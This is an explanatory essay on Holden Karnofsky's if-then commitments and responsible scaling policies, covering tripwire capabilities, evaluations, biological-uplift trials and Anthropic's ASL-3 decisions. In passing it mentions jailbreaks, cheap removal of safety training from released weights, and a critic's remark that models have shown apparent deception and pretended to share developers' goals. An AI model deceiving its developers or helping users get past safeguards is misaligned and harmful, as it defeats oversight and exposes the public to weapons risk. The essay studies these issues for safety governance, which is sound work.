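# Holden Karnofsky's "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction" and its argument

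## What the paper proposes and where the idea came from

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule about artificial intelligence that takes effect only when an AI system becomes able to do something dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, explained the idea in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, published the paper in September 2024. Karnofsky is concerned with catastrophes large enough to matter for international security, which AI could cause, for example, by speeding up cyberattacks or helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

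Karnofsky thought no AI model of 2024 could yet cause that kind of harm, but abilities were changing fast and nobody could forecast them well. Serious precautions are expensive and slow developers down, so a government that imposed them immediately would burden developers whose models posed no such danger, possibly for years. But if it waited for clear proof of danger, the precautions might take longer to build than the next model. Karnofsky therefore proposes deciding in advance which precautions each ability would require, without setting a date for them.

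Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have risk mitigations Y in place. If needed, the developer will delay deploying or developing the model until the mitigations are ready. Karnofsky calls X the tripwire capability. In his example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

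The commitment depends on the delay clause. A developer can keep an if-then commitment either by having the mitigations in place or by not having a model with the capability. If it is about to reach the capability without the mitigations, it can therefore keep its word only by delaying. Without the clause, the company could work on the mitigations in good faith, miss its target and release the model anyway.

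### Model weights, jailbreaks and evaluations

The models at issue are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training one produces its model weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and can undo its restrictions with a little more training. Karnofsky cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. So once weights are stolen or published, controlling what users may ask no longer works as a precaution.

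This is also why a commitment may have to cover development as well as release, since a thief can steal an unreleased model. Anthropic (2023) made the same distinction in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. When Karnofsky wrote, jailbreaks could get a model to help with nearly any task. Making a model reliably refuse harmful requests while still answering the rest was an open research problem, and he saw no guarantee that anyone would solve it by a given date. To satisfy the "then" part of a commitment, a developer therefore needs evidence that determined people fail to get around its safeguards, in addition to the refusal training itself. That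 evidence usually comes from red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to break the safeguards.

Evaluations test what a model can do, and without them nobody knows whether the "if" has come true. A good score can show that a capability is present, unless the model has memorised the answers, but a poor score is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the same model might succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or further training. Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He therefore proposes a buffer, with precautions required once tests suggest that the tripwire is near, before a model has clearly crossed it. Under Anthropic's first policy, which he quotes in the Carnegie Endowment paper, the company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind a model,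 and aimed for a sixfold margin between the point that triggered its tests and the level it feared.

### Origins in responsible scaling policies

Karnofsky was describing a framework that he had helped to create. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, on what its staff named responsible scaling policies. Their first post on the subject, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, came out on 26 September 2023. Under such a policy a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or improving its models until those protections get better. METR wanted each policy to cover five matters:

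- the dangerous capabilities that mark the limit
- the protections needed to contain them
- the tests that would give early warning
- the response, including a readiness to pause
- the means by which outsiders could check that the developer keeps its word

METR's two illustrations were help with biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR thought a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely for more extreme capabilities, such as the potential to bring about human extinction. In the post, METR credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content, and thanks Karnofsky and METR's Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky describes his part a little more broadly, saying he collaborated with METR to define such policies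 and make a public case for them.

Karnofsky wrote the 2024 paper as a visiting scholar at Carnegie, and in January 2025 he went to work for Anthropic. His *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) acknowledged "a significant conflict of interest" because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her has had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He added that the measures he advocates would, if anything, lower the value of those holdings.

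Anthropic was the first of the companies to adopt such a policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. In the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". OpenAI published a "beta" Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

When Karnofsky compared these documents, they had much in common, but some made firmer commitments than others. Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. For these, Anthropic promised security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and no deployment until thorough red teaming found no risk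 of catastrophe. It also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, both before and after mitigations. It would deploy a model only if the score after mitigations was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" (the Xs in Karnofsky's formula) and listed graded measures for security and deployment (the Ys), but it did not say which measures went with which levels. It left that choice to case-by-case judgement and said it intended to supply the mapping later. Its delay clause was also looser. If a model reached a warning threshold before the mitigations were ready, DeepMind would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit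 that grades AI companies on safety, describes later versions of DeepMind's framework as requiring mitigation plans or a suspension of deployment at the critical levels.

The idea reached a wider group at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government (2024) announced the pledge as a "historic first". The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If mitigations could not keep risks below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies by then,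 according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so the other thirteen were promising to write commitments later. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the official page of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

The companies in Seoul agreed to set thresholds for how much risk is too much, whereas Karnofsky's if-then commitments are tied to specific capabilities. People ultimately care about risk, but it is harder to measure because it depends on who might misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. A tester can at least try to find out whether a model has a particular capability.

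### Where the term comes from

In his acknowledgements, Karnofsky credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to a paper by a group of prominent AI scientists and governance experts, which exists in two versions. In the first, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major AI companies to lay out "if-then commitments", meaning particular safety measures they would take if they found particular "red-line" capabilities in their systems. The final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul pledge. It kept the phrase and added a passage on policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, so that strict requirements arrive quickly if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

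Karnofsky took the term "if-then commitment" from Bengio and colleagues and broadened it. They use it for commitments that companies should make "to bridge the time until regulations are complete", and they list the power to halt development separately, among the things governments must be ready to do. Karnofsky applies the term to binding rules as well as company promises, and he makes delay part of the definition. Bengio and colleagues place a heavier burden of proof on developers. They argue that society cannot assume powerful future systems are safe until proven unsafe, because tests miss things, and they want developers to make a structured case that the risks are acceptable. Under Karnofsky's formula, a developer can continue as long as its tests show a comfortable distance from the tripwire. The protection this gives depends heavily on the quality of the tests and the size of the buffer.

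### Pauses, compute thresholds and rules for every model

An immediate pause would stop the development of more powerful AI now, whatever the tests show. An if-then commitment may also lead to a pause, but only if a dangerous capability becomes apparent before the protections are ready. Some early readers worried that conditional pauses would crowd out an immediate one. A month after its first post, METR responded by editing the text to say that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation. In a note on the edit, METR mentioned readers' concern that it might seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one "if it could be achieved globally and reliably". Karnofsky himself has said publicly that the world would pause AI development if the decision were all up to him. But he worked on responsible scaling partly because he thought it could appeal to people outside the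 communities already worried about AI.

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is easy to measure and which outsiders can verify. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how large a role such thresholds should play, and some warned that developers can game them and that the thresholds quickly become ineffective. But the experts widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy. An if-then commitment is triggered by what a model can do, such as coaching a weapons-maker, whatever the model's size. Company policies still use compute to decide when to test models. Anthropic's fourfold rule did this, and OpenAI planned to rerun its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

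Other safety rules apply to every model regardless of what it can do. A developer might have to publish a description of each model's abilities and limitations, or enforce an acceptable use policy. Such rules can be combined with if-then commitments, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which listed measures of this kind for the company's existing models and reserved demanding security and red teaming for ASL-3. The division seems to depend mostly on how burdensome a measure is, since a burdensome one is easier to justify once there is a specific danger for it to contain.

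### Who could adopt it, and how settled it was

In Karnofsky's framework, developers can adopt if-then commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could also publish non-binding advice on where to set the tripwires. As of mid-2024, most of the discussion concerned voluntary company policies.

Karnofsky calls the paper "a primer on an emerging framework". He writes that work on the framework should count as "experimenting and prototyping", and that many of the tests and precautions of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. He says if-then commitments suit preventable dangers that arrive as a small number of discrete catastrophes. He thinks it may be better to notice and react to harms that build up through many smaller incidents.

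The term caught on to some extent. Karnofsky (2024) repeated the definition that December in a follow-up on possible tripwires, and two months later METR's policy director, Painter, used the phrase in a talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). The company policies Karnofsky had compared soon changed. Anthropic replaced its original text with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) on 15 October, about a month after the paper came out. OpenAI later replaced its beta framework with a second *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks three areas of capability instead of four.

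## The worked example: an AI that can advise on weapons of mass destruction

Karnofsky explains most of his framework through a single commitment, about AI models that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He thinks someone with the right experience could make some of these weapons on a fairly modest budget, and could perhaps coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. Few people have that experience, and very few of them want to use it to kill. If an AI model could give the same help, anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser, so many more people could attempt an attack. Karnofsky adds that tight enough controls on key materials and services might stop even a novice with excellent advice.

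### The commitment and its thresholds

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, the tripwire is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky roughly defines these terms in the notes. The person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field. A substantial chance could mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

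Karnofsky's 10 percent is a novice's overall chance of success with the model's help, whereas companies tend to ask how much the model adds. The threshold in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic technical backgrounds. The two standards can lead to different conclusions. If a model raised novices' chance of success from 1 percent to 4 percent, four times as many attempts would succeed, but the chance would still be well below 10 percent.

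Once a model can give advice on weapons of mass destruction, its developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting that advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

As safeguards for deployment, Karnofsky mentions training the model to refuse, using AI to monitor and report harmful requests, and trying to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. A red team, perhaps from outside the company, would test these measures and certify them only if it could not extract advice on weapons of mass destruction. The team's failure would be weak evidence that the safeguards work unless its members were about as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

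Security is harder to specify because one weak point can undo many good practices. Karnofsky points to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on how much security a developer needs to protect its model weights from different kinds of attacker. Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew on these guidelines in their policies. The example requires protection only from terrorists, and keeping weights from a foreign intelligence service would take much stronger security.

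Terrorists can download any model whose weights are published, so the commitment, read literally, forbids the open release of any model past the tripwire. When he discusses open models directly, Karnofsky sees a case for such a ban, but he also thinks that open models have especially large benefits and that some risks might justify tighter safeguards on private models without justifying an end to open release. He leaves the question unsettled, which is a serious gap in the example because safeguards on one company's model achieve little if an equally capable model is free to download.

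### How to test for the tripwire

Ideally, researchers would recruit determined and reasonably talented novices, give them basic equipment, the internet and the AI model, and tell them to make and release a weapon. A control group would try the same thing without the model. Nobody could run this experiment, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes.

The closest substitute is slow, expensive laboratory work on a harmless task that resembles the hardest parts of making a weapon. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI, advising novices over Slack while a control group works alone. This would show which steps are hardest, and researchers could use the transcripts to write questions for quicker tests, though it would not measure any existing model. It would also test the basic theory of the threat, because if novices failed even with an expert's help, an AI as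 good as that expert would be less alarming.

Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, such as asking a model questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these questions is far easier than guiding someone through a weapons project, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be near the tripwire, while one that does well may or may not be. These tests can therefore reassure a developer only while models do badly on them. But the research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that AI systems had come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, well above human experts.

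Karnofsky (2024) anticipated this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that did well on such a test might still lack the tripwire capability, but there would be no practical way left to check. He thought the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability, and act accordingly.

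To avoid underestimating a model, Karnofsky wants people experienced at getting strong performance from models to make a serious attempt to do so, with enough time and resources. Test designers also try to keep their questions and answers off the public web, so that models cannot memorise them. The buffer allows for some of the remaining error.

Small trials can also mislead by chance. (The calculations here are not from Karnofsky's paper.) Suppose that novices using a certain model have a 10 percent chance of success. A group of 20 will all fail about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the power 20), so a developer that saw 20 failures could not rule out that its model had reached the tripwire. With 29 novices the figure falls to about 4.7 percent, just under the 5 percent that researchers conventionally accept. A trial comparing two groups would need far more people, about 435 in each, to have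 an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 percent to 10 percent at the usual level of significance.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, so in Karnofsky's terms it acted within the buffer. The company had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, so it decided to protect its next top model whether or not that proved necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside red teamers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, and said it might remove the protections if further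 testing showed they were unnecessary.

The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model came from expert red teaming, virology tasks, knowledge questions and trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial at any of the six other companies it assessed. A graded plan gives more information about each participant than a pass or fail, but the groups were very small and a written plan leaves out the laboratory work.

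To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. It concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which get past safeguards reliably, because experts advised that a weapon-maker would need repeated help over a long period. Bounty hunters and other red teamers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them. This is a looser standard than Karnofsky's, under which the red team certifies the safeguards only if it fails to get past them. For security against attackers other than states, the company limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions.

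### Trials of AI help for novices

A month after the Opus 4 release, a group called Active Site began a trial much like the laboratory experiment Karnofsky had described. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Luca Righetti of METR, one of the study's two senior authors, had earlier given Karnofsky detailed comments on his paper. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their work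 did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), which was not a significant difference. The trial's designers had expected far higher success rates, 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without, and the low rates made a difference harder to detect. At the 6.6 percent rate of the group without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

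Some other results favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices somewhat or more than doubled their chance of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that did not reach significance.

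The trial does not settle whether the models had reached Karnofsky's tripwire. By a standard calculation, four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 13 percent, which includes his 10 percent. The conditions also differed, since participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory, while the attacker in his scenario has six months. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine their separate tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

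AI made a much larger difference in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it. On one demanding virology test, AI raised the average score from 0.051 to 0.277, and novices with AI often came close to human experts or beat them. There is less evidence from hands-on work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also compared AI and internet access with internet access alone, but it was only a small pilot.

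One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from written advice. Participants in Active Site's trial seemed to find this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In one planning step, participants chose materials from a supplied list. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate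 at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit. This seems plausible, but the prediction is based on the records of an old trial, and a novice who gets past the planning stage may still fail in the laboratory.

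Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is itself a weak defence. They write that beginners can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, that only expert judgement takes years, and that the simplest routes to harm do not require such judgement. Active Site's results partly support them. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at a cell-growing task that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Yet well over 90 percent of each group failed to complete the core sequence, so learning one basic skill was far from carrying out the whole process.

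### The grey zone

Karnofsky came to describe Anthropic's situation after it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a grey zone, in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. In February 2026, he said that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, despite a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were forthcoming. He did not name the trial, but it may have been Active Site's, which Hong and colleagues published that month. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to imagine that models would cross a single line, early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks and late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. Anthropic's review of its policy also noted that it is difficult to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, according to AiNews in *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with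 risk reports, external review*.

A buffer more or less guarantees a grey zone, because a developer that acts on early warnings acts before it has proof. Acting without proof is tolerable when the precaution is a classifier, but much harder to accept when it is a long delay or when the developer wants governments and rivals to act as well.

Evidence since then has made it harder to argue that the risk is low. Models keep improving on the tests that SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* combines into a single index, and Rodriguez and colleagues have weakened the most reassuring laboratory result. Anthropic has also become less tentative. According to a summary called *CB Threat Models*, it included two more uplift trials in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview and judged that the model had probably crossed the novice threshold. By September it was offering one model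 in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1. Only Fable has the additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

It is still hard to show that the risk is high. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview in this category "very low but not negligible". The risk can be that low even if the model has crossed the threshold and could help novices significantly, because its safeguards may block most of them and few people may attempt an attack. But outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's judgement. An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to run larger tests with human participants and arrange independent risk assessments.

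The grey zone has therefore narrowed on only one side. A larger laboratory trial with current models would probably do the most to narrow it further, but it is hard to finish such a trial before the models are out of date. Participants in Active Site's trial gained access to GPT-5 partway through, and by the time the results appeared six months later, companies had already replaced the models tested.

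### Six candidate tripwires

Karnofsky was concerned about more than advice to novices. In his December 2024 sequel, he proposed six tripwires and explained how he had chosen them, which he said companies had not done for theirs. He wanted each capability to pose a plausible threat and to have some prospect of arriving fairly soon. The precautions should be difficult, since developers can adopt easy ones right away, and the description should be concrete enough to guide the design of limit evals. The potential damage should also be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could respond to early incidents before the losses became enormous.

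| Tripwire capability | A demanding test for it |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs attempt a safe task of similar difficulty with the model's help |
| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
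| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber specialists use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities | Vulnerability researchers use the model and measure whether they find more |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts build an AI campaign and compare it with traditional methods in randomised experiments |
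| Doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or greatly accelerating AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, while developers watch for faster progress |

Karnofsky was less sure of some of these than others. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires, partly because defenders could use the same AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. For persuasion, he thought the best response might sometimes be to allow its wide use, so that people willing to break the rules would gain no special advantage. He included AI research because it could lead to many other dangers, including the rest of the list, before anyone had precautions ready. Most of the six had received some exploratory threat analysis, but none had yet received an in-depth public report.

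## The argument for agreeing on precautions in advance

Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments rests on five premises, though he does not list them. First, dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone has built the precautions. Second, a conditional rule imposes little burden if those capabilities never arrive. Third, people who disagree about when the capabilities will arrive can accept the same rule. Fourth, a public target makes companies prepare. Fifth, a company that does not have the precautions ready will wait until it does. Karnofsky has since changed his mind about part of this argument, mostly the fifth premise.

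### Capabilities may arrive before the precautions

Karnofsky concedes that preparing for AI models that don't exist yet is inherently difficult, but he thinks it may be necessary because precautions can take so long to build. A developer that started building them only after seeing a dangerous capability would have to choose between releasing an unprotected model and stopping for an unknown period.

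One objection is that a company cannot prepare early without knowing what to prepare for. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may turn out to be ones that have received little attention, or that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's later changes to its own policy support him. Its first policy treated early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that the ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first set, and made it a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing. It added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Painter also came to see as the more important turning point.

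Karnofsky replies that many threats call for the same mitigations, so strong security for model weights would probably help against dangers that nobody foresaw. This argument works for dangers that depend on somebody stealing a model, but less well for those that come from a company's own use of its models, such as automated AI research.

In December 2024, Karnofsky gave a broader defence of early, imperfect commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents, and with medicines, which companies can test in trials. Nobody can study an AI system that does not exist yet, and mature risk management for AI could take decades. He finds it neither appealing nor realistic to delay AI development for that long, or to let it continue without any risk management in the meantime.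 He argues that companies should instead publish commitments as a "minimum viable product", a first version just good enough to try out, and improve them through use. He suggests that critics focus less on whether the policies are rigorous and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. He found few public revisions, so companies were not doing especially well by that standard.

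This does seem to be how people learn to manage a new risk. But when a company rewrites a tripwire, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it did so because the tripwire was badly chosen or because it had become inconvenient.

### A conditional rule costs little if the danger never comes

If no model ever reaches the tripwire, a developer has to do little more than write a plan and run tests. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, recommended if-then commitments to people who wanted "evidence-based" regulation, since no restrictions apply until there is evidence for them.

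Suppose a set of precautions costs 10 and would avert a harm of 100 if a certain capability arrived. If the chance of its arrival is p, doing nothing is worth zero and taking the precautions now is worth 100p − 10. Under a conditional rule, the developer takes the precautions only if the capability arrives, so the rule is worth 90p, assuming that tests are free and never wrong and that the precautions can be ready in time.

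| Chance that the capability arrives | Precautions now | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −9 | +0.9 |
| 50 percent | +40 | +45 |

A sceptic who puts the chance at 1 percent would reject immediate precautions but gain slightly from the conditional rule. That gain disappears if testing costs more than 0.9, or 9 percent of what the precautions cost.

In practice, the interim burden can be larger than that. Anthropic found that comprehensive testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, so it moved to testing every six months. Painter reports that some frontier companies have fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean taking the whole team off its research.

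The argument is also in some tension with the premise that precautions take a long time to build. If they do, a developer has to start before the tripwire is reached, so some of the spending is no longer conditional. Suppose it must spend 3 of the 10 in advance. The rule is then worth about −2 to the sceptic, who would prefer no rule, while the person who expects the capability with 50 percent probability still values it at 43.5. So the slower the precautions are to build, the less the rule is worth to people who doubt the danger.

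### People who disagree about timing can accept the same rule

Karnofsky presents the conditional rule as a compromise. People who think the capability will arrive soon can expect precautions soon, while those who think it will arrive late or never can expect little beyond evaluations. In the table, both people prefer the conditional rule to acting now, although one thinks the danger is fifty times as likely as the other does. Painter likes the approach because it replaces an abstract argument about the speed of AI progress with a discussion of particular threats and how to test for them.

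The agreement depends on how accurate the tests are, though. If they miss the capability some fraction m of the time, and the harm then occurs, the conditional rule is worth only 90p(1 − m). The person who puts the chance at 50 percent will prefer to act now if the tests miss more than one time in nine. Someone who puts it at 90 percent will prefer this if they miss more than one time in 81. A greater harm also lowers the miss rate people can tolerate. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the person at 50 percent can tolerate only one miss in 99. The people most worried about AI therefore need the most accurate tests before they can accept the compromise, and the trials of AI help for novices showed that accurate tests are hard to get.

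This helps to explain a dispute from 2023, when Karnofsky called responsible scaling policies "a robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. He was very worried himself, and put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and in roughly the current way. Several readers who were at least as worried objected that the compromise left them out. One wrote that it is not obviously right to compromise with people whose work has a high chance of killing you, and feared that companies would try to pass imperfect tests instead of making their systems safe. Others thought that a policy could do harm if people mistook it for sufficient protection. Karnofsky answered that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution than he did, because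 he thought working with them was most likely to bring progress. That choice is defensible, but it makes his claim narrower than it first sounded.

The compromise also offers little to people who worry mainly about harms that build up gradually, which Karnofsky thinks fit the framework badly. In his December 2024 article, he lists lost jobs, invasions of privacy and amplified bias among common concerns about AI, and none of these has an obvious tripwire.

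Another critic doubts that the agreement would hold once its condition was met. The critic suggests that a sensible if-then commitment written in 2020 would have required a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deception or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done, or nearly done, everything the critic lists, and development has continued. The critic concludes that companies should act as if they had made those commitments, and pause until safety researchers agree on what mitigations are needed and the companies have put them in place.

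Nobody actually made the 2020 commitments, and it is easy to list warning signs once they have appeared. Some capabilities also turn out to be less alarming than they first seemed, as Anthropic decided about early autonomous replication. But the critic has a point that conditions easily change as they get closer to being met. Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two in March 2025, replaced both parts with a single threshold in February 2026, and reworded that in April and again in July. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may all have been improvements, but people who accept a condition years in advance may not be agreeing to the same thing.

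### A public target makes companies prepare

A company that expects to reach a tripwire in a certain number of years can work out what staff and research it will need by then. Karnofsky hoped that this would also produce a "race to the top", with developers competing on mitigations because they could not release powerful models without them. Painter says he has seen companies hire more people for security and safety after adopting such policies. Managers who had regarded the work as good publicity realised that it could delay their next model.

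The most detailed evidence is a long account of how Anthropic's policy had worked, which Karnofsky published in February 2026 after working mainly on the policy for a year at the company. He has a large stake in Anthropic's success, but much of what he reports is unflattering. It is also hard to know what the company would have done without the policy.

Karnofsky calls the policy's main benefit a forcing function, meaning a public target that pushes a company to do safety work it would otherwise put off. It worked best for jailbreak resistance. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. The policy was the main reason researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests. Many other departments also had to cooperate, for instance to run the classifiers cheaply,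 handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and extend the same protections to partners' platforms. People with other priorities did this because everyone knew the company had publicly set the goal. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security target had mixed results. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff, but also to concentrate on a few measures to protect model weights, perhaps at the expense of many small improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. This weakens Karnofsky's earlier suggestion that weight security is a good all-purpose precaution. Employees also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it required that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time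 available. On 14 May 2025, the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft.

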